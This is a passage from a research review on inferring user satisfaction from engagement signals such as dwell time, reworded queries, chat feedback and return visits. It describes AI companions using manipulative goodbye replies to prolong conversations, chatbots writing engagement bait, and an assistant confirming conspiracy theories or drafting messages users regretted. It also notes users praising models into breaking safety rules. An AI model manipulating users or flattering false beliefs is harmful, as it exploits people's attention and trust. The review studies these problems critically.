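The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The abstract describes the goodbyes as real, but only the replies came from real products.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. People who received a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. Those who received "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds.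 The averages for the other four manipulative replies were between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because a promise of one more thing invites people to ask what it is, and a plain goodbye doesn't. The participants were also paid and had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Still, a company that counts messages or minutes would record all the extra conversation as engagement.

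Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger was linked to more messages and words for all five manipulative replies, but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick retort and leaving. A second experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a plain goodbye after chats of 5 or 15 minutes. After the longer chats, people rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100 with the "one more thing" reply and 52 with the plain goodbye, but they rated their enjoyment about the same, at 57 and 58 respectively. The shorter chats gave similar results.

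De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which someone had replied after a manipulative message. In 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were being polite. One person asked "Are you threatening me?" In a log that contains only message counts, that question would look the same as a message sent out of interest.

Some of these tactics may drive users to leave the app for good. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the character grabbed the user's arm, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The "one more thing" reply, which had prolonged conversations most, averaged 43, not significantly different from neutral. A company watching for complaints and cancellations could therefore miss the most effective tactic. However, these people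 were imagining what they would do, and nobody followed real users to see whether they left.

The study doesn't establish whether the apps behave this way because of training that rewards longer conversations, instructions from developers, or something else. A similar case in general-purpose chatbots suggests that training is not always responsible. In early 2026, people complained that some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models were writing engagement bait. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*, an online post, reports 450 test runs using a question about raking a yard that had often produced the bait. The bait never appeared without a system prompt, which is the set of instructions a company places before a conversation. The author could still get it on the ChatGPT website on 16 March, but not on 17 March.

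In May, OpenAI released a new default model for ChatGPT that asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users may then send fewer messages and leave sooner, so a measure based on session length could record this improvement as a drop in satisfaction.

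## Interpreting repeated queries and follow-up messages

A user who asks again leaves more evidence than one who closes the tab, because the log contains two queries to compare. A reformulation is a new query or message that restates or modifies the previous one, and search engineers usually treat it as a sign that the first results were poor. Reformulations are also far more common than explicit feedback.

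### How software recognises a reworded query

The simplest test of whether one query reformulates another compares their words and the time between them. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) gives a rule that needs no training data. It divides the number of words two queries share by the number of words in the longer one, and counts the second query as a reformulation if the result is at least 0.35 and the queries are at most five minutes apart. Suppose someone searches for "la map", gets maps of Los Angeles, and types "louisiana map" a minute later. The queries share one word out of two, or 0.5, so the rule correctly links them. But "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four words out of five, so the rule would also link those if they were typed within five minutes, although the person has moved on to a different question.

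Better software first groups words into phrases by comparing how often neighbouring words appear together on the web with how often they would by chance. This keeps "new york city" as one unit, so the two New York queries share only one of their two key phrases.

The software also has to recognise different words for the same thing. It allows for small spelling mistakes, and it looks words up in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. Two words match if

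2 × depth of their closest shared ancestor ÷ (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2)

is more than 0.5. With invented depths, if "sofa" and "chair" both sit on level 8 and meet at "seat" on level 7, the score is 14 ÷ 16, or 0.88. The software would treat them as the same, even if the person had found a sofa and started looking for chairs.

One classifier combined these comparisons with the time between the queries and the overlap in their results. It agreed with human judges about what was a reformulation 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the simple rule.

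### How well rewording predicts dissatisfaction

An example in *Beyond Clicks* shows how a follow-up query can suggest that the first search failed. Someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", spent 36 seconds on a result, then searched for a woman's death in an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota. The page was about an accident in 2010, and they probably wanted one from the day before. The 30-second rule would count the first search as a success.

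To test this more widely, the researchers took pairs of consecutive queries from a week of a search engine's logs in mid-2011. At least three people examined each session and voted on whether the user had been satisfied with the first set of results. The final test used about 6,000 pairs.

| How the method recognises a satisfied query | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user clicked something | 39% |
| The user clicked something and stayed at least 50 seconds | 61% |
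| The next query does not look like a reformulation | 79% |
| A classifier that uses both clicks and the next query | 84% |

The published error rates imply that roughly 60% of these queries had failed, so labelling every query a failure would have been about 60% accurate. Predictions based on clicks alone were much less accurate, and the best dwell-time rule barely matched that 60%.

Rewording a query was more reliable evidence of failure than not rewording it was of success. The method that used only the next query was right 98% of the time when it predicted dissatisfaction, but only 65% of the time when it predicted satisfaction, because some people give up on a question and search for something else.

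The test favours reformulation in two ways. It includes only queries that the user followed with another in the same session, which leaves out everyone who clicked a result, found what they needed and stopped. In a separate week of logs, a third of queries had no follow-up query. The judges could also see the next query when they decided whether the user was satisfied, so they may have relied on the same clue as the classifier.

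The time between similar queries also matters. In that separate week of logs, queries had 30% fewer long clicks than average when the user followed them within five minutes with another query that shared at least one significant word. When the gap was longer, they had 40% more than average. Someone who comes back later with a similar query may have read something useful and want more of it. Even similar queries in quick succession can come from a satisfied user. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities types "how tall is" repeatedly, and may read each answer on the results page without clicking, which is good abandonment.

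The same paper uses data from an earlier study in which 218 people rated 7,628 search tasks as they finished them. They were satisfied with 90% of the tasks that took one query and 81% of those that took two, and still with 71% of those that took five. In successful tasks, people often picked up a new term from a page they had read and used it in their next search, while in unsuccessful ones they tended to rearrange the same words.

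### Struggling or exploring

A long run of related queries can come from someone who can't find an answer or from someone who is learning about a subject. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of each. One person kept rephrasing the question of whether a tax program would work for more than one year. Another began with "career development advice" and ended with "what is a resume".

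The researchers took 3,000 sessions from Bing's logs for March 2013, each with at least three different queries on the same subject. Crowd workers reviewed the queries and clicks and judged that users were struggling in 36% of the sessions, exploring in 40%, and exploring with some difficulty in 23%. The table combines both kinds of exploring.

| | Struggling | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries per session | 4.36 | 4.50 |
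| Later queries | Stay close to the first | Move away from the first |
| Words added and removed | Fewer | More |
| Clicks on results late in the session | Fewer | More |
| Time on clicked pages | Shorter | Longer |
| Typical topics | Software, downloads | Shopping, travel, entertainment |

The difference in the number of queries was not statistically significant, so a team that only counts queries can't separate the two. Changes from one query to the next were the most useful features for a classifier. Dwell time needs careful interpretation, since struggling users often stayed much longer on the pages they opened after their last query, presumably because they had finally found the answer.

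A classifier that saw the whole session correctly identified whether the user was struggling or exploring 82% of the time, compared with 64% if every session was labelled as exploring. With only the text of the first query, its topic and what other people had done after the same query, the classifier was right 74% of the time, rising to 80% after three queries. A search engine could therefore offer help while someone is still struggling.

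Knowing the session type also raised the accuracy of predicting whether the search succeeded from 71% to 74%, or to 77% when the session type came from the crowd workers' own labels. But the workers also judged success, and they were interpreting strangers' searches. Hassan, White and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have learned which clues the workers relied on rather than what the searchers experienced.

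### The Bing bug that raised searches and revenue

In one Bing experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the number of different queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and for revenue per search, so the bug seemed to be a success.

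People who got bad results had to search again, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked more useful next to those results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

They recommend splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. People want to finish a task in as few searches as possible, so queries per session should fall as the search engine improves. They also come back to a search engine that has helped them, so sessions per user should rise. Bing's total number of queries also depends on how many users it has, but the design of an A/B test fixes that number.

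In the invented example below, the total points in the wrong direction for both changes.

| Version | Queries per session | Sessions per user per month | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| With a bug | 2.3 | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| Improved | 1.8 | 10.4 | 18.7 |

A team that looked only at the last column would release the bug and reject the improvement.

Neither queries per session nor sessions per user is safe to use alone. Queries per session also falls when people give up sooner, so Kohavi and colleagues say that a team should reduce it only if people still complete their tasks. That condition is sensible, but the team then needs another way to tell whether people succeeded. More queries may also be a good sign when people are exploring. Sessions per user is harder to inflate by making results worse, though someone who gives up and tries again an hour later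 also adds a session. The paper gives no figure for sessions per user during the bug, so it doesn't show whether this measure would have caught the problem.

The same mistake can affect advertising. A search engine that buys ads to attract visitors might judge each ad by how many queries people make after clicking it. It would then pay more for ads that lead people into long, frustrating sessions.

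### What people write to a chatbot

In a conversation, the person looking for the Greenfield accident could have written that they meant yesterday's. A chatbot's log can therefore show what the user objected to, as well as that they asked again. But *Feedback by Design* (2026), reviewing earlier work on chat logs, notes that only a minority of messages contained an explicit correction, and that most of the usable feedback came from short retries and terse follow-ups. A follow-up may also have nothing to do with dissatisfaction. A user who writes "Now translate it into French" probably liked the English version.

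Microsoft researchers developed a method called SPUR in 2024 to estimate satisfaction from these messages. *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* describes its three steps, each of which uses a language model. First, the model reads conversations that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and extracts the words that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then summarises the patterns into two rubrics, one listing ten signs of satisfaction and the other ten signs of dissatisfaction. Finally, it uses the rubrics to score other conversations, including unrated ones. Clear praise is a common sign of satisfaction. Signs of dissatisfaction include open frustration and changing the subject after the chatbot makes a mistake.

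*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a SPUR-style scoring prompt. The model lists the numbers of the signs it found, then gives a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. Mistakes are easier to trace because an engineer can see which sign led to a verdict.

Microsoft tested SPUR on rated Copilot conversations using weighted F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. SPUR scored 77.4 and GPT-4 without the rubrics scored 74.1, so most of the performance came from GPT-4's ability to read a conversation. An open-source reward model scored 17.8. Microsoft attributes this to such models learning from the ratings of people who weren't in the conversation. But guessing at random between two labels would usually score around 50, so the low score may be partly due to how the researchers converted the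 reward model's scores into labels.

The test covers only conversations that users rated, and users who give ratings may express their feelings more openly than others. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), other researchers tried SPUR on three different collections of dialogues, where its scores ranged from 32 to 67 depending on the collection and the measure. The comparison put SPUR at a disadvantage because the collections included neutral conversations and SPUR has no neutral label, so the researchers had to treat satisfaction scores near the middle as neutral.

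### How often users give feedback, and why

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, so it contains more tests and trick questions. The researchers read about 110 conversations and labelled every message after the first. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback could be a rephrased request, a request for clarification, or a statement that the answer was wrong, with or without a correction.

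Feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 109 of 111 messages across both collections. Most of the feedback was negative.

These shares are much higher than a company should expect across all its conversations. Every conversation in the sample had at least two user messages, so people who asked one question and left don't appear in it. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had collected examples of feedback. Feedback is also difficult to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

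They used this detector to look for causes of dissatisfaction in a larger sample. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere, so they explain little of the dissatisfaction. The positive feedback was more worrying because, in both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. Praise therefore has the same weakness as a thumbs-up when a company uses it as a reward.

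### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They used GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, to write new answers to requests that had led to negative feedback. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in another they added the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

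The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions written by people. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. A language model grades the answers in both benchmarks.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
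| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training gave the best MT-Bench scores and the worst WildBench scores of the three kinds of training. With LMSYS data, using the complaints improved Vicuna's MT-Bench scores but not Mistral's, and again gave the worst WildBench scores.

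Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on failures may help only with easier questions, or it may teach a model to guess what people want beyond what they asked for, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when it is precise, as WildBench requests tend to be. The second explanation seems more convincing to the extent that complaints reflect personal preferences. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the first request with a vegan recipe will disappoint most people who ask for pasta. A language model judged that only 48% of the real negative feedback in the paper's sample should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

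Wang and colleagues got better results on WildBench with DRIFT, which uses the disliked answer mainly as an example of what to avoid. They started with 88,920 WildChat conversations that other researchers had labelled using SPUR. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. For each disliked answer, the model being trained received the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, then wrote a new answer. Training treated the new answer as better than the disliked one. After each round, the updated model wrote new answers for the next round.

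After two rounds with all the data, the WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.3 for a 14-billion-parameter model. An alternative method, which used the answers users liked as good examples and the model's own answers as bad ones, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9.

On AlpacaEval2, which also uses a language model as judge, DRIFT raised the win rates of both the smaller and the larger model by 9 points. But the smaller model's WildBench answers also became about 10% longer, and judges often favour long answers. Correcting for length reduced the AlpacaEval2 gain to 3 points for the smaller model and about 1 point for the larger.

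It is also unclear how much of DRIFT's improvement came from user feedback. When the smaller model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, it still scored 51.0 on WildBench. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on a dataset in which GPT-4, not users, had scored the answers, and the larger model reached 59.3, slightly more than with real dissatisfaction. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the training method, whatever the source of the bad examples. A test using randomly chosen old answers as the bad examples would have helped settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

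The two studies also measured success against different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with the original model and with other ways for a model to learn from its own answers. Liu and colleagues compared their method with training on a stronger model's answers to random requests, which is a harder test. Mistral's rise from −19.0 to 31.8 would look like a large improvement if the original model were the only comparison. But the choice of baseline can't fully explain the studies' different results, because Vicuna ended up below its starting score.

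Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute some of the disappointing results to the language models used as judges. They asked models to revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the complaint and 70% when not. A small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked another language model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases when the large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when the small one had.

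This suggests that a benchmark could miss real improvements. However, a language model also judged which problems had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. It agreed with them much more on answers into which the researchers had deliberately put errors. On those, it chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. The experiment also tested single revisions, not training. Poor judging may have hidden some of the benefit in Liu's study, but language models also graded the tests on which DRIFT improved. None of the three studies asked the people who had complained whether the new answers were better.

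## Checking a signal against satisfaction

To find out whether a signal reflects satisfaction, a team has to define satisfaction, collect direct evidence of it from a random sample, and measure how well the signal agrees with that evidence. Then it tests whether changes to the product move the signal and satisfaction in the same direction. The studies of dwell time, abandonment and reformulation above mostly measured agreement without running this second test.

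### Choosing a target and collecting it

Approval in the moment, task success, preference on reflection and longer-term good each need their own evidence. A rating box under the answer measures approval in the moment. A survey a week later comes closer to measuring preference on reflection. The team may not need the user's opinion to measure task success, because it can check whether the code ran or the booking went through.

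The sample should be random, and the team has to decide whether to sample sessions or users. A random sample of sessions contains many from heavy users, while a random sample of users counts everyone once. Only some of the people who receive a survey will answer it, but the team has logs for everyone, so it can at least check how respondents differ from the rest.

Suppose a company surveys 10,000 random sessions and gets 600 answers (all the numbers in this example are invented). Of the sessions with an answer, 65% lasted more than 30 seconds, compared with 45% of all the sessions surveyed. If 85% of people with long sessions and 70% of people with short ones say they were satisfied, then

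as collected: 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 70% = 80%

reweighted to match all sessions: 0.45 × 85% + 0.55 × 70% = 77%

Reweighting corrects only for differences that appear in the log. If annoyed people with short sessions ignore the survey more often than contented people with short sessions, 77% is still too high.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a badly chosen sample can reverse a result. The researchers studied a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells its services to parents of unmarried adults. A language model scored sales conversations on seven qualities, and the researchers checked the scores against later purchases. The procedure is the same for checking a signal against satisfaction, although a purchase is a different outcome. In a pilot with 14 conversations, higher scores seemed to go with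 fewer sales. But the researchers had drawn the conversations with human salespeople from completed sales and picked those with AI salespeople for high engagement, and none of the AI conversations led to a purchase.

They then analysed 60 conversations by human salespeople only, 25 of which had ended in a purchase, and the paradox disappeared. Purchases had a correlation of 0.37 with scores for finding out what the customer needed, 0.35 with scores for pacing, and 0.02 with scores for remembering the context. An equally weighted average of all seven scores had a correlation of only 0.27, because the useless scores diluted the useful ones. Giving more weight to pacing and none to memory raised this to 0.35, but the researchers chose and tested the weights on the same 60 conversations, so the improvement would probably shrink on new ones.

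### Why correlation across users is not enough

Even if people in the sample who stay longer are more satisfied, a change that makes people stay longer may not make them more satisfied.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use a quick measurement, or surrogate, in place of an outcome that takes years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a surrogate can predict survival even though improving it doesn't help patients survive. One reason is that a treatment can also affect survival directly, for example if its toxicity can kill patients in the long term.

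The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced arrhythmias and was approved, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

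The same thing could happen with dwell time. In the invented table below, a video app has three equally large groups of users, who rate their satisfaction out of 10. The app then starts playing the next video automatically.

| Users | Minutes before | Satisfaction before | Minutes after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Regular | 15 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| Keen | 25 | 7 | 28 | 6 |
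| Average | 15 | 6 | 18 | 5 |

Both before and after the change, people who stay longer are happier. Each extra ten minutes goes with one more point of satisfaction, so a team relying on this pattern would expect three extra minutes to raise average satisfaction from 6 to 6.3. Instead, the average falls to 5, and every group is less happy than before. Keen users stay longer because they like the videos, but the change makes everyone stay longer for a different reason.

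An A/B test that measured only minutes would count the change as a success. To learn how often the signal and satisfaction move together, the team has to survey users in both versions for many different changes. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring a proxy on how strongly effects on it correlate with effects on the long-term outcome, how often the two effects have the same direction, and how often they have opposite directions for particular groups of users. The last measure matters because a proxy can work on average and still mislead a team about a group such as new users.

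Surveying both versions is expensive. If about 80% of users are satisfied and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point, it needs about

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 25,000 answers

from each version. If 5% of people answer, that means half a million invitations per version. This is why teams look for signals that respond quickly and in large numbers. But *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected movements in the long-term measure.

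A team can also rely on earlier tests, with some risk. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) says this requires similar users, a stable relationship between the signal and the outcome, and changes that affect the signal in similar ways. A relationship that held for fifty changes to page layout may not hold for a new language model.

### How Meta checked a score against its own experiments

The most detailed recent example of such a check comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict the engagement results of A/B tests on a deployed AI assistant before running them. Each test took seven days and used up traffic, so the company could try only a few of its candidate versions.

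A classifier trained on logged conversations predicted whether the user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. Each candidate version replied at 4,832 fixed points in past conversations. A language model helped choose these points by identifying moments when a good or bad reply would make a difference. The classifier scored each reply, and the candidate's raw score was its average minus the current version's average.

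A formula then combined the raw score with three other facts known before the test. One was whether the candidate belonged to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability. Meta withholds the other two, although features for answer length and formatting density appear in the supplement. The researchers fitted the formula to earlier experiments and froze it.

Li and colleagues break the question of whether such a score works into three alignments, which a team should check in order:

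1. The behaviour in the training label has to match the outcome. If returning within six hours has little to do with engagement over a week, even a perfect classifier predicts the wrong thing.
2. The classifier has to respond to real differences between assistants. It learned from the answers of past versions and may misjudge a new style of answer.
3. The test conversations and the formula have to preserve the differences that appear in live experiments.

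The order matters because a later step can't repair an earlier one. No adjustment to the formula will help if the label is wrong.

The researchers had 489 comparisons between a candidate and a control version, from 27 experiments. Of these, 286 came from a set that included experiments used in development, so they are weaker evidence. Another 90 came from the first five experiments after the freeze, and the main test used 113 from the next eight. The score counted as a prediction only when its uncertainty range excluded zero, and an experiment counted as showing an effect only when its own range did. For the frozen formula, F1, which penalises both wrong predictions and missed effects, was

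2 × 58 correct predictions ÷ (75 predictions + 68 effects) = 81.1%

| The 113 later comparisons | Raw score | Frozen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear effect in the experiment | 17 | 17 |
| F1, all comparisons | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| F1, 78 comparisons within a tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| F1, 35 comparisons between tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% |

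The raw score, which a team would get by training a classifier on return visits and doing nothing more, was wrong about the direction more often than it was right. All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different tiers. The first batch after the freeze had shown the same reversal, with all 22 of the raw score's predictions between tiers in the wrong direction.

The paper doesn't establish why this happened. People may often come back within six hours because the first answer didn't work, and this ambiguity makes repeated queries hard to interpret.

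The formula's large advantage comes mostly from the tier. In the first batch, a version that used only the tier, with uncertainty ranges borrowed from the full formula, reached 97.8%, and when the tier was removed, the wrong predictions returned. The classifier also contributed in an earlier set of 84 comparisons, where the tier alone reached 48%, the classifier alone 64% and the full formula 87%. But Meta uses the score mainly to choose between training checkpoints or between system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. Within a tier, the formula's gain over the raw score was 3.7 points, with a plausible range from 0 to 11, so there may be no gain.

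The researchers made every prediction before the relevant experiment, which is a strength, but they chose the analysis afterwards, including the split by tier. They also tested the system only as a whole, so they didn't separately confirm that the label matches the outcome or that the classifier works well on new assistants.

Even a perfect result would have shown only that the score predicts engagement. "Engagement is not user welfare," Li and colleagues write, and the six-hour label can't separate people who return because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't. They warn that a system tuned towards this target could reward needlessly long conversations, and they recommend using the score only to decide which versions to test. They also tried five other evaluation tools used at Meta, some of them language models acting as judges, on a separate set of 157 comparisons.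 The best of these reached 47%, compared with 72% for the calibrated score. The tools may be poor, or they may measure quality well and engagement may not follow quality.

A company could use the same procedure with surveyed satisfaction as the outcome, though this would cost much more, as described above. It would first have to decide that satisfaction is a better target than what people do.

### Whether people's choices show what they want

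Economists call the case for trusting behaviour "revealed preference". A person who watches another video gives up time for it, but can state a preference in a survey without giving up anything. People may say they want documentaries and then watch comedies every night because they enjoy them. A company that ignores what they watch and follows what they say might give them an app they admire but don't use. It might also be imposing its own idea of what they should want.

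Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, reply that people often do things they don't want to do. A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping the host takes the bowl away. A host who keeps refilling it could be making things worse while trying to help, though refilling a bowl of salad is probably fine.

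They turn this into a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item in a feed, the considered self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next item with probability p, whatever the considered self wants. An item is worth v while the considered self still wants more and nothing afterwards. The user's time is worth W per item elsewhere. On average,

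items seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If p is zero, the second term in each formula disappears. People then see more items and benefit more as q rises, so a platform can safely use the number of items seen to judge the benefit. This is the strongest form of the revealed-preference case. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
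|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly more tempting | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Better content | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The very tempting feed and the feed with better content produce almost the same engagement (19 and 20 items), but the user gets a benefit of 1 from the first and 20 from the second. A platform that measures only the number of items can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, engagement rises until the considered self decides that visiting is no longer worthwhile, and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users.

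Engagement can also mislead without temptation, when content keeps people longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for, like a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. But in the model, maximising engagement works well if nothing in the feed is very tempting in this sense and all of it is about equally valuable.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of feed a platform has. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. The platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. But it shouldn't simply minimise the difference, because someone who never visits spends no unwanted time there.

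The paper argues from a theoretical model and has no data on real users. It also assumes that a user's considered preferences are the real ones, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute.

Some evidence suggests that people engage with things they don't want. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. Many described continuing with a recommended item after realising they weren't interested, which the paper calls tolerance. Most recommender systems would record this as interest. The researchers changed how the training data labelled this behaviour on a video platform with millions of users, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. A defender of revealed preference could accept this result, because retention is itself a measure of behaviour. The paper acknowledges that people also return out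 of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, some of whom took part more than once, giving 1,730 responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. "Yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1.

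| Average answer | Engagement ranking | Most recent first |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.526 | 0.507 |
| Political tweets | 0.465 | 0.519 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, but they preferred its tweets to those in a chronological list by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. These results suggest that time on the site is a poor measure of what people want. The ranking also selected political tweets whose authors seemed much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and across all tweets its choices left readers feeling worse about people on the other political side.

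On average, engagement ranking did slightly better than no ranking, so this doesn't support a sweeping claim that it gives people what they hate. But the extra time people spent greatly overstates the improvement, and a team looking only at the average would miss that the ranking did worse on politics.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed. However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Giving people what they say they want may therefore make their feed more comfortable but narrower. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets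 avoided most of this problem, although the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They also answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in a row, so some were probably tired by the end.

The choice of behaviour matters too. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Each user said how much they cared about values such as tradition, achievement and caring for others, and a language model identified the values posts expressed. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking favoured.

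Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly matched them, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on individual behaviour is limited, because it covers 961 actions by 149 people and only 6.8% were replies. It still suggests that a company can trust some kinds of behaviour more than others.

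### Ratings at the time and later regret

Milli's participants judged each tweet as they read it, so the study gives little evidence of what they thought a week later. The study of Claude conversations described earlier comes closer to capturing later judgements, because some of its transcripts include regret. Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, which they call disempowerment, and they distinguish the potential for disempowerment from cases where a transcript shows that it happened.

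The most common severe risk in 1.5 million ordinary conversations was that the user would form false beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Clear signs of actual harm were much rarer. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. In another group of about 50, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted stories that the assistant had confirmed. Some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

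As described earlier, people gave high ratings to conversations with the potential for harm, but not to those where they had acted against their own values. This supports Kleinberg's side, but the above-average ratings from people who had adopted a false belief are a problem for both sides. A survey a week later would help with the drafted messages, because those users knew that something had gone wrong, but it would not detect the cases where people still held the false belief. To detect those, a company has to check whether what the assistant said was true.

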